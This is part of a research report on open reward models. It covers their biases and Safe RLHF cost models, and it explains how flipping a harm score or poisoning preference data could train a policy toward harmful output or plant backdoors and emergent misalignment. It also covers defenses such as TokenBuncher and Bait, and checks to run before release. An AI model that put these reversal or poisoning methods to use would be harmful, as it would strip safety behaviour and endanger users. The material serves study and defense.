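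### From one word to full responses

Developers train reward models on whole responses and use them to judge whole responses, so a model's score for the word "freedom" alone may be a poor guide to how it would rate three paragraphs of career advice.

Christian and colleagues' main evidence on longer answers comes from their 2025 paper. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score, so they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method developed to find text that makes chatbots break their rules. It uses the network's gradients to pick a token to try replacing, and repeats the process to search for a higher or lower score. The results resembled the one-word lists. The best short answers to "the greatest thing ever" contained "LIFE" or "LOVE", and the worst contained code.

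The 2026 paper cites these results as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer text. But the search covered only one reward model, built on Gemma 2 2B, so it cannot show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer answers. The winning answers were also often nonsense, such as one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", so they show what raises the score but not how the model ranks sensible responses.

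Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied full responses. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models, and measured how closely each answer fitted the style of a particular language model *m*:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

The term *s* is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A positive difference means the answer is more natural for *m* than for the typical model among nine others. This difference correlated with the scores of all five open reward models tested. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Familiar styles therefore affect scores on full responses, though they account for about 1% of the variation in ranks on average and at most 16%.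 The study did not test agency or communion.

For some traits, preference data may matter more than the base model. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model on questions it could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B favored the user's suggestion 31% and 24% of the time. Ai2's RewardBench 2 model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58% of the time.

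The reward models also gave higher scores to confident answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. The researchers could reduce this bias by editing the network's internal state. They averaged the states for hedged answers and for direct answers, took the difference between the two averages, and removed the component in that direction before the network computed the score. The same technique did not fix the bias toward agreeing with users, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

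Another Oxford study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven older open reward models with American opinion polls. The models scored every possible answer to 493 survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but their rankings of the groups from best to worst matched were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Describing a member of a group in the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

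The method may have produced some of this agreement, which seems at odds with the wide disagreement over single words. A reward model whose scores hardly vary gives every answer nearly the same probability, so it resembles any group whose opinions are evenly divided. Several such models could rank the groups alike without sharing any opinions.

### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for social bias with complete sentences in May 2026, and have since revised their paper. It covers 27 models, including 11 DPO-trained policies, and analyzes five reward models in depth. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a sentence about a person and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report the results as log-odds. The table converts these into the percentage of pairs in which the stereotype scored higher, so 50 means no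 preference:

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | 51 | 64 | 58 | 43 | 40 |
| ArmoRM | 54 | 67 | 61 | 46 | 46 |
| INF-ORM | 53 | 63 | 61 | 44 | 44 |
| InternLM2-7B | 41 | 52 | 48 | 33 | 33 |
| Eurus-RM | 55 | 64 | 60 | 50 | 42 |

Skywork's model looks neutral, with an overall figure near 50%, because its preference for stereotypes about gender and profession nearly cancels its preference against those about race and religion. The figures for religion are uncertain because they rest on only 78 pairs. Of the 27 models, UltraRM-13B had the strongest overall preference for stereotypes, at 68%. Elle had found the same tendency in UltraRM with the same test.

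InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes best, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant, stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. The other four models scored the relevant sentence higher in 87% to 95% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B no longer preferred irrelevant text, and it no longer tended to avoid stereotypes overall.

A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. ArmoRM had almost no preference here, even though it had the strongest gender bias of the five on StereoSet. Skywork's model preferred the male version in 73% of pairs, and Eurus-RM preferred the female version in 65%. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence cut Skywork's figure to 61%. Processing the same inputs in batches of a different size changed 2% to 20% of decisions, so small differences on this test mean little.

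Ghazaryan and Dönmez then compared these results with RewardBench scores for 24 of the models. Higher-scoring models were more accurate on questions about safety, moral norms and ethics (correlation 0.80). They also avoided racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes more often. But the scores were almost uncorrelated with the direction of gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09), and their negative correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes on StereoSet (−0.37) was not statistically significant.

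The associations for race and religion disappeared when the researchers compared models within the same base-model family. They conclude that a model's family predicts these biases better than its benchmark score does. But the higher-scoring models also tend to be newer and larger and to share preference data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base model.

Skywork's two v0.2 models allow a closer comparison because both were trained on the same preference pairs. The Gemma-based 27B model has the higher RewardBench score, 94.0 to 92.8. On Moral Stories, which tests whether a model favors actions that follow social norms, it chose correctly in 65% of pairs, compared with 91% for the much smaller Llama-based model.

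## Reversing a safety score: cost models and harmful objectives

The Oxford studies and others found biases that developers did not intend. A reward model that works as intended can also cause harm if someone optimizes toward the wrong end of its scale. The risk is clearest with cost models, which already give harmful responses their highest scores.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) describes how PKU-Alignment used its cost models to make Alpaca, a 7B chat model, safer and more helpful.

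### Separate scores for help and harm

Ordinary preference data require annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. If a user asks for something dangerous, a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and annotators may resolve the conflict differently. Dai and colleagues therefore asked for separate judgments. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

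The team trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. For the cost model, they added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_+\, C(x,y_+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_-\, C(x,y_-)\big)$$

Here *y*₊ is the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and *y*₋ is the less harmful one. The label *s* is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A harmful response with a cost of 2.0 adds 0.13 to the loss through its own term, while one with a cost of −2.0 adds 2.13.

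Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, these costs have a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues describe the zero point as an imaginary response, on the border between safe and harmful, that the model compares with every real one. A positive cost is meant to indicate harm on any prompt, so a developer can use the same cutoff everywhere. On test data from all three rounds of the project, a cost model trained on data from every round put 86% of responses on the correct side of zero. It was less reliable at deciding which of two responses was more harmful, ranking only 70% of pairs correctly.

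### How training combines the scores

Dai and colleagues wanted the highest possible reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. They turned this into a single objective with a multiplier, λ:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big], \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d$$

The constant *d* sets how strict the limit is, and λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the policy is safe enough, which gives helpfulness more weight. The team also tried seven fixed weights. The extreme ones sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable λ.

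The limit applies to the average cost, not to each response. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so the policy could meet a limit of zero while giving one clearly harmful answer.

The method worked well. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the policy's responses to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca. Human judges also rated the final policy considerably more helpful.

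### What the publishers said about misuse

Dai and colleagues released the data and training code from all three rounds, including prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. They warned that a bad actor could use the data to fine-tune a language model "with reversed objectives", strongly discouraged this, and asked for responsible use. Their warning concerns the dataset, but the published cost models carry the same risk and are easier to misuse because they are already trained.

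Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) gave a similar warning in *Safer-Instruct* about their dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs. Each pair contains a harmful text and a safe reply to the same prompt, so anyone can swap the "preferred" and "dispreferred" labels and train a harmful model. Skywork made the same swap for a good purpose, on pairs that its filter had rejected.

Shi and colleagues call this "not a particularly new risk", because any dataset of parallel texts allows it, including those used to turn negative sentences into positive ones. The method is not new, but the harm also depends on the data. Reversed sentiment data might train a model to write negative reviews, whereas reversed safety data would train it to produce hate speech or encourage self-harm. However, most of the harmful text in Safer-Instruct came from existing datasets and public forums, so the release mainly saved anyone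 wanting to misuse it the work of collecting the text and matching it with prompts.

The two groups chose different safeguards. Shi and colleagues planned to require a signed data-use agreement that encourages only ethical use. With such an agreement, the publisher knows who has the data and may deter careless users, but can't stop someone who signs in bad faith.

### What a change of sign does

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous and the policy has three possible responses. The numbers are invented. The last two columns apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 1. One column subtracts the cost, as safety training does, and the other adds it.

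| Response | Cost | Probability before training | Cost subtracted | Cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and offers a safe alternative | −3 | 90% | 99.7% | 6% |
| Gives a vague answer with a warning | 0.5 | 9% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Complies in full | 4 | 1% | 0.001% | 74% |

A developer who generates all three responses and keeps the one with the lowest cost gets the refusal, while someone who keeps the one with the highest cost gets full compliance. Both use the same cost model, and its scores are equally accurate in either case.

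Selection can only rank responses the policy already generates, so it can't find a harmful answer if the policy never complies with harmful requests. If the policy complies once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 16 responses has about a 15% chance of containing a harmful answer.

In the example, training raises full compliance from one response in a hundred to about three in four. The trained policy no longer needs the cost model, and the person who trained it can share it with others. However, the formula only redistributes probability among responses that the policy could already give. A policy that lacks the knowledge to answer a dangerous question does not gain it from a score, although it may become more willing to guess.

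### Two precedents

*Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) describes an accidental reversal. The team was training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, and while reorganizing the code they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while optimizing for negative sentiment. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

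OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The team had an ordinary reward model rather than a cost model, but their instructions had given it one sharply defined kind of bad answer. OpenAI suggested letting any labeler stop a training run that seems to be going wrong, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line.

The other reversal was deliberate. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, prepared a talk on misuse for an arms-control conference. The company's software normally penalized toxicity when it proposed new molecules. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, but the company made none of them.

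The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design system and how many candidates the search then finds. It did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody synthesized or tested them. The same caution applies to language models, since a high score from a cost model is a prediction of harm and can be wrong.

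The company's researchers recommended offering such models through an online interface and providing code and data on request. For a cost model, this protection would depend on the provider noticing and refusing suspicious use, since anyone who receives scores can reverse them.

### How much an open cost model adds

Several research groups have shown experimentally that training a chat model with a reward that favors harm can remove its safety behavior. Their experiments also suggest that attackers could get such a reward from several sources. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) simulated an attacker with a purpose-made scorer for each kind of harm. Later, *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a small existing model that rates harmfulness, and *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) mainly used a general language model as the judge. If a lone researcher can make a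 suitable scorer, and a general model can replace one, withholding a cost model would not prevent this kind of attack.

How well an open model would work as a guide has to be inferred and depends on the type of model. An ordinary reward model is probably a poor guide when reversed because, as Christian and colleagues found, its scores tend to distinguish only coarsely among bad answers. A policy trained on the reversed scores might stop making sense. OpenAI's accident shows that this isn't guaranteed, especially if a penalty keeps the text fluent and the labelers had singled out one kind of bad content.

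The argument is much weaker for a dedicated cost model. Its developers collected labels specifically to separate harmful responses from safe ones and to rank degrees of harm, so its scores should be more informative where an ordinary reward model's are coarse. The scorer in Feng and colleagues' experiments was effectively a cost model, and it was good enough for the simulated attack to work on undefended models.

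Even so, a cost model is an imperfect measure of real harm. Crowdworkers can judge whether instructions look dangerous, but they usually can't tell whether the instructions would work. Much of the Safe RLHF data also came from a weak 7B model, so its cost models may be unreliable on the more sophisticated answers of current policies. They also rank about 30% of pairs incorrectly, which leaves many errors for a policy to exploit. For example, it could raise its cost score by sounding menacing without becoming more useful to a criminal.

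Cao gives an example of this kind of failure. Late in one simulated attack, an undefended model answered a dangerous request with near-repetitions about "highly unstable" substances and no usable instructions. This shows that a reward for harm can be hacked like any other reward, though one example isn't enough to establish how often it happens.

An open cost model like those from Safe RLHF probably saves an attacker some work without making a new kind of attack possible, so its marginal risk seems small. A general chat model can also imitate a crowdworker's judgment of an offensive reply. The risk would be greater for a scorer that contains scarce expert knowledge, such as a toxicity predictor, which can summarize laboratory results that an attacker could not easily reproduce.

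### Defenses against harmful reinforcement learning

Since attackers have other sources of scores, researchers have concentrated on protecting the policy. Cao's defense, reward neutralization, relies on the fact that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. Cao trained models to answer harmful requests with very short refusals that contain no explanation or technical detail. A harm-seeking scorer should give all such refusals similarly low scores. The defense is meant to create the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues had identified as an obstacle to useful training.

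Cao tested the defense on three open models, using new prompts about biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The table gives harmfulness at the end of the simulated attack, on a scale from 0 to 10. All the models had scored 0.3 or lower before the attack.

| Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The difference is large, but the experiment has several limitations. The same scorer supplied the attacker's reward and measured the result. Cao trained the defense separately for each kind of harm, so it may not protect against others. In the printed example, the defended model's final answer was a meaningless fragment, which suggests that a low score can reflect a damaged model as well as a firm refusal. Cao also doesn't report testing whether the defended models remained useful for ordinary requests, where a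 model that learns to refuse in a few words might become curt or overcautious.

TokenBuncher, the defense that Feng and colleagues presented at a security conference in November 2026, addresses some of these gaps. It trains the policy to be nearly certain of its next word when it responds to a harmful request. Reinforcement learning needs varied responses to compare, and Feng and colleagues proved that the size of each training update shrinks as this variety disappears:

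$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le K \sqrt{\bar H(\pi_\theta)}$$

The left side is the size of the update signal, *H̄* is the policy's average uncertainty about the next word, and *K* is a constant. When *H̄* approaches zero, the signal does too, regardless of the attacker's reward. The method also adds random noise to the probabilities of unlikely words. The noise has little effect in normal use, but an attacker who makes those words more likely also amplifies the noise, which degrades the model's answers to harmful requests into nonsense.

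Feng and colleagues attacked three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms and measured the share of harmful responses on two safety tests. The share was between 43% and 86% for undefended models and never above 2% for defended ones. Four earlier defenses, designed mainly to resist training on harmful examples, gave little protection.

The defended models also stayed useful. Their scores on two mathematics tests and one general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points, and they answered 88% to 96% of safe questions that sound dangerous, about 2 to 3 points less than before. Protection was weaker when the attack used requests unlike those in the defense's training data. In that case, the share of harmful responses reached about 14% on both safety tests, roughly twice the original model's share before any attack but far below an undefended model's share after an attack.

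Huang and colleagues designed Bait for a different setting, in which a company trains a model on a customer's behalf and the customer supplies the reward function. The company secretly mixes some plainly harmful responses, the "bait", with the policy's own and sends them all to the customer for scoring. It then computes

$$\delta = \bar r_{\text{bait}} - \bar r_{\text{policy}}$$

where the two terms are the average rewards of each group. If the bait averages 8 and the policy's responses average 1, δ is 7, and the company can infer that the reward function favors harm. Whenever δ is zero or higher, it multiplies all the rewards for that prompt by −1. The customer's scores then train the policy to avoid what the customer wanted, so the sign reversal that creates the threat also serves as the defense. An open cost model used as a reward for harm should be easy to catch this way, because it is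 built to score such bait highly.

In tests that mixed harmful training with three ordinary tasks, Bait lowered the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5, while average accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed at about 68%. Results on two of the three tasks varied considerably between runs. Huang and colleagues also simulated a customer who knew about the defense and tried to evade it. Bait missed more of the harmful scoring in this test, but the attack still failed. Bait also requires the company to train and keep a model that produces harmful responses, and a thief could misuse that model directly.

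Bait cannot protect a policy whose weights are already public, because the attacker then controls the whole training process. That leaves only defenses built into the weights, and it is doubtful that these last. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) tested six such defenses against continued training on harmful examples, and all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released.

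## Reward models corrupted by small amounts of bad data

A developer who downloads an altered reward model may not know what it favors, unlike someone who reverses the scores of an intact cost model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, October 2026) showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 bad preference pairs can make a leading open reward model prefer harmful advice, even on subjects that the pairs did not cover.

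Researchers call this kind of spread "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, when language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### Training on one field of bad advice

Puri and Prakash used language models to generate preference pairs in eight fields: careers, finance, home repair, law, medicine, relationships, sports and computer security. Each pair contains a realistic question, a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. In one medical pair, a parent asks what to do after a feverish two-year-old has a first seizure. The sound answer is that a doctor must see the child that day, while the harmful one plays down that need. The questions don't include the user's plans or beliefs, so a reward model cannot learn the harmful preference by favoring answers that agree with the user.

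The researchers fine-tuned two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as chosen. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward models could not do well on the test just by recognizing one writer's style. As a control, the researchers also trained each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. The table shows how often each version scored the harmful answer higher:

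| Fine-tuning data | Llama version | Qwen3 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Polite medical advice | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 95.7% |

The paper also gives 95.5% for the Llama version trained on financial advice, but the paper's results by field for that version average 97.6%. The Llama version trained on medical advice preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields, including 100% for home repair and 55% for relationships.

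The effect was weaker on questions that did not resemble the training data. On 800 pairs built from Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, the altered Llama versions preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time, and the Qwen3 versions 24% and 51%. The four versions preferred it 69% to 100% of the time on a question about a husband, but 0% to 13% of the time on one about historical figures. The models seem to have learned a preference for bad practical advice more than for harm in general.

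The control is also not fully neutral. Its politer answers were 29% longer on average and often left out specific causes or alternatives. When the researchers trained all of the Llama version's weights instead of a small added set, the control's preference for harmful answers rose to 19.4%. A developer who wanted only a warmer tone could therefore accidentally weaken a reward model's judgment of advice.

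### Comparison with language models

Puri and Prakash trained the underlying chat models on the same pairs, either by imitation of the harmful answers or by DPO. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability per token to the harmful answer:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
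| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but the two kinds of model were measured differently. A reward model's score directly measures preference, while the probability a language model assigns to a text also depends on how ordinary the wording is. That may be why the untouched chat models started near 25% and the reward models at zero. A closer comparison would score the language models by the log-ratio of a text's probability after training to its probability before.

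The chat models' behavior changed less than their probabilities. The models trained by imitation gave harmful answers to between 1.2% and 8% of the open-ended questions, while those trained by DPO gave none in 800 attempts.

### Changes inside the network

The final layer of a scalar reward model compares the network's internal state, a long list of numbers *h*, with a fixed list *w*:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha$$

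The angle α measures how closely the state points in the direction of *w*. A state at less than 90° gives a positive score, and one at more than 90° gives a negative score. Fine-tuning hardly changed *w* or the length of *h*, so the change in scores came almost entirely from the angles. For the Llama version, the paper's measurements imply these averages:

| Fine-tuning data | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
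|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Polite medical advice | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

All three kinds of training reduced the difference between the two angles from 15° to little more than 1°, which Puri and Prakash call compression. This happened even in the control, where sound answers stayed slightly ahead. Only the harmful data then moved the harmful answers past the sound ones. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference in the Llama versions had already shrunk by about 70%, but they still preferred the harmful answer in only 3% to 8% of pairs.

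The researchers attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning itself, but a penalty they used in training, which pulls scores toward zero, may also explain it. In its usual form, this penalty is a coefficient, here 0.01, times the square of the pair's combined score. For two sound answers that each score 30, the penalty would be 0.01 × 60² = 36, compared with an ordinary loss of about 0.7 for a pair the model scores equally. The researchers report no run without the penalty, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether compression is necessary for the reversal.

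### What a benchmark score hides

On RewardBench 2, the Llama version scored 83.8 before fine-tuning, 79.0 after training on harmful financial advice and 78.5 after training on harmful medical advice. The unaltered Qwen3 version scored 77.9, so a developer choosing by overall score would pick either altered Llama version over it. The Llama version's safety score fell more, from 96.3 to 89.8 after the financial advice and 85.3 after the medical advice, but neither figure would look alarming without the original score for comparison.

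Whenever a policy trained on such a model wrote bad advice, it would receive a higher reward. The smaller score differences would not necessarily prevent this from affecting training, because GRPO normally divides scores by their spread. But Puri and Prakash did not train any policies, and they describe the risk to users of downloaded models as inferred, not demonstrated. They also tested only two reward models, both from Skywork, and ran almost every experiment once.

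### Deliberate poisoning of preference data

An attacker could also add bad pairs to a public preference dataset and wait for others to train on it. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who wants a chatbot to praise or criticize a particular company or group. The added pairs made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The resulting reward models were still about 72% to 73% accurate on ordinary pairs, but they strongly favored the planted opinions. After three rounds of best-of-N training, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, and praise was easier to plant than criticism. An attack counted as successful if the policy expressed the planted opinion in at least 10% of its answers and did so increasingly often.

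Other experiments suggest that bad data affects the policy less reliably than it affects the reward model. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that the reward model was easy to poison but that poisoning the policy took considerably more bad data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two language models trained by DPO on partly poisoned preference pairs both improved on the benchmark. The planted opinion appeared in 30% of test cases for one model and 7% for the other.

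*PoisonBench* (2024) found that larger language models were not inherently more resistant to poisoned data. The effect of poisoning grew with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, so the first few bad pairs do more damage than the same number added later.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found the poisoned pairs hard to detect because they closely resembled the ordinary ones. As a defense, they recommend training the reward model and the policy on data from separate sources. To test this, they had a clean reward model rank answers from poisoned policies. It chose few answers with the planted opinion until most of the candidates contained it. They did not train a policy on the clean model's choices, so the test only simulated the defense. The separation is also hard to achieve with open reward models, many of which share training data.

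### Known cases

Several poisoned reward models are publicly available, but their publishers label them as poisoned. Rando and Tramèr's research group at ETH Zurich, which publishes as ethz-spylab, offers a 7B model from their study to users who accept a warning about harmful outputs. The group also offers *competition reward trojan1*, which comes from a 2024 contest in detecting hidden behavior. No undisclosed poisoned reward model was known as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence of safety, because such a model could score normally on every test its users run.

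Attackers do use public model repositories for other purposes. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). These models carried malware or malicious instructions, not altered preferences, and a malware scan would not detect a reward model that scores bad advice above good advice. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft also treat poisoned datasets and model files as a threat to coding agents.

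### Checks before adoption

A developer should first establish where the file came from. Downloading from the original developer's account avoids altered copies, and pinning the exact version protects against later changes. In the main campaign that Düzgün found, the attacker added the malicious instructions after uploading the files. If the original is available, comparing checksums will show whether a copy differs from it. These checks do not help if the original developer trained on bad data, and outsiders cannot inspect the data behind models such as Skywork-Reward-V2.

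The next check is to compare the model's choices with those of a reward model that has a different base and different training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean reward model did not share the poisoned models' preference for the planted opinions, so a comparison like this can expose such a preference. Disagreement does not show which model is wrong, so someone has to read the pairs on which they differ.

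The test pairs should cover the subjects on which the policy will give advice. On 20 pairs like those used by Puri and Prakash, their Llama version trained on harmful medical advice would get about 17 or 18 wrong, while the original would probably get none wrong. A small, targeted test can expose a fault that barely changes the score on a large benchmark, but it is much less likely to find a preference that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

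Developers can also test whether a reward model's choices survive harmless changes to the text. Zang and colleagues applied Reward Auditor, their test with ten kinds of changes, to 26 models using chat questions from RM-Bench. By the paper's table, 22 of them had at least one statistically significant loss of confidence, although the text says 21. Translating the responses affected all 22, and replacing words with synonyms affected 20. The table below gives the average loss of confidence divided by its standard deviation, with significant results in bold:

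| Reward model | Typing errors in prompt | Random link in prompt | Synonyms in responses | Translated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 27B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | **0.23** | **0.21** | **0.44** | **0.44** |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.05 | 0.19 | **0.35** | **0.44** |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | **0.27** | **0.26** | **0.45** | **0.55** |
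| ArmoRM | −0.06 | −0.17 | **0.35** | **0.50** |

The Skywork model family that scored best on accuracy benchmarks was therefore not its most stable. But the significance thresholds vary between tests, so the Gemma model's result of 0.18 for translation, which was not flagged, is not clearly better than a flagged result of similar size.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether instability affects training. With each of five stable and five unstable reward models, they trained one policy under normal conditions and another with altered prompts and response styles. GPT-5 compared each pair of policies. The less stable the reward model, the worse the policy trained under altered conditions did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from both ends of the stability range probably strengthened the correlation, and ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

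A reward model can pass this audit even if it has been tampered with. Zang and colleagues tested no poisoned models, and a model that consistently gives bad advice higher scores could appear stable. The audit's results also depend on the scale of the scores. If a change to the text reduces a score difference from 30 points to 10, the Bradley–Terry probability remains almost exactly 1, so the audit registers no loss.

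A developer who has the weights can also look for warning signs inside the network. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal state into many features. It looks for features that become unusually active when a change to the text reverses the model's choice. The changes include paraphrases, added phrases such as a claim that the answer is safe, and planted triggers. Suppressing these features corrected many of the wrong choices without retraining. However, the researchers needed examples of both normal and altered inputs to find the features, and a developer who doesn't know an attacker's trigger would not have examples that contain it.

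## Deciding whether to publish: benefits, risks and rules

A developer who publishes a reward model cannot take it back, so the decision has to allow for whatever others might do with it later. The table compares what each use or misuse requires and what people could turn to if the developer withheld the model:

| Use or misuse | What it requires | Substitute for a withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy | Scores, in large numbers | A language model as judge, a new reward model, or DPO on public data |
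| Filtering data | Scores, in large numbers | The same judges, though Skywork's language models filtered poorly without human guidance |
| Judging other models | Scores, and fixed weights to repeat the test later | A downloadable chat model |
| Auditing values | Scores for a survey, weights to study the network, data to find causes | None, since another model may have different values |
| Gaming the score | Scores, though weights make the search easier | Possibly a similar reward model with the same errors |
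| Reversing a harm score | Scores | A language model told to rate harm, or a small purpose-built scorer |
| Tampering | Weights to alter, or a way to add bad pairs to the data | Another open model or a public dataset |

Reversing a harm score takes less access than a thorough audit. An attacker needs only the scores and can use any scorer that detects harm. An auditor who wants to know which responses Skywork-Reward-V2 scores highly has to examine that model, preferably with its weights and training data. Partial restrictions can therefore hinder auditors more than attackers.

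### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that debates over open-weight models should focus on marginal risk, which is the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. For example, an open model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is already online. The paper reviews seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and finds that six left out part of the analysis needed to establish marginal risk.

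"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) assesses the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rates the risk from models that search for software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so that rating may no longer hold. The paper finds a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and the finished models were much easier to use than Photoshop.

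The test has six steps. Applied to an open cost model, the most worrying kind of reward model, they give the following:

| Step | Open cost model |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | An individual or small group uses the cost model as a reward to train away an open chat model's refusals |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers can already remove refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples, without a reward model |
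| Describe existing defenses | A company that trains models for customers can screen their reward functions, but nobody can screen training on an attacker's own machines |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The attacker saves the work of building or prompting a scorer, but simulated attacks have succeeded with other scorers |
| Consider new defenses | Developers can make a policy more resistant before releasing it, but the protection may not last |
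| State the uncertainties | The cost model may guide an attack better than a general language model does, especially if it contains expert knowledge |

The added risk seems small, but the evidence is indirect. The experiments on harmful reinforcement learning did not compare an open cost model with a general language model as the source of the reward. Researchers could train the same policy with each and compare the resulting harm and the effort required.

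The test also covers only intentional misuse. It leaves out accidents, such as a chatbot learning from a downloaded reward model to avoid mentioning minority groups, although accidents may be more common than attacks. A fair baseline for an accident is what the developer would have used instead, which might have been another reward model with similar faults.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not compare risks with the benefits of a release or the drawbacks of not releasing. It also cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk is therefore a reason to consider publishing, but is not enough by itself to justify it.

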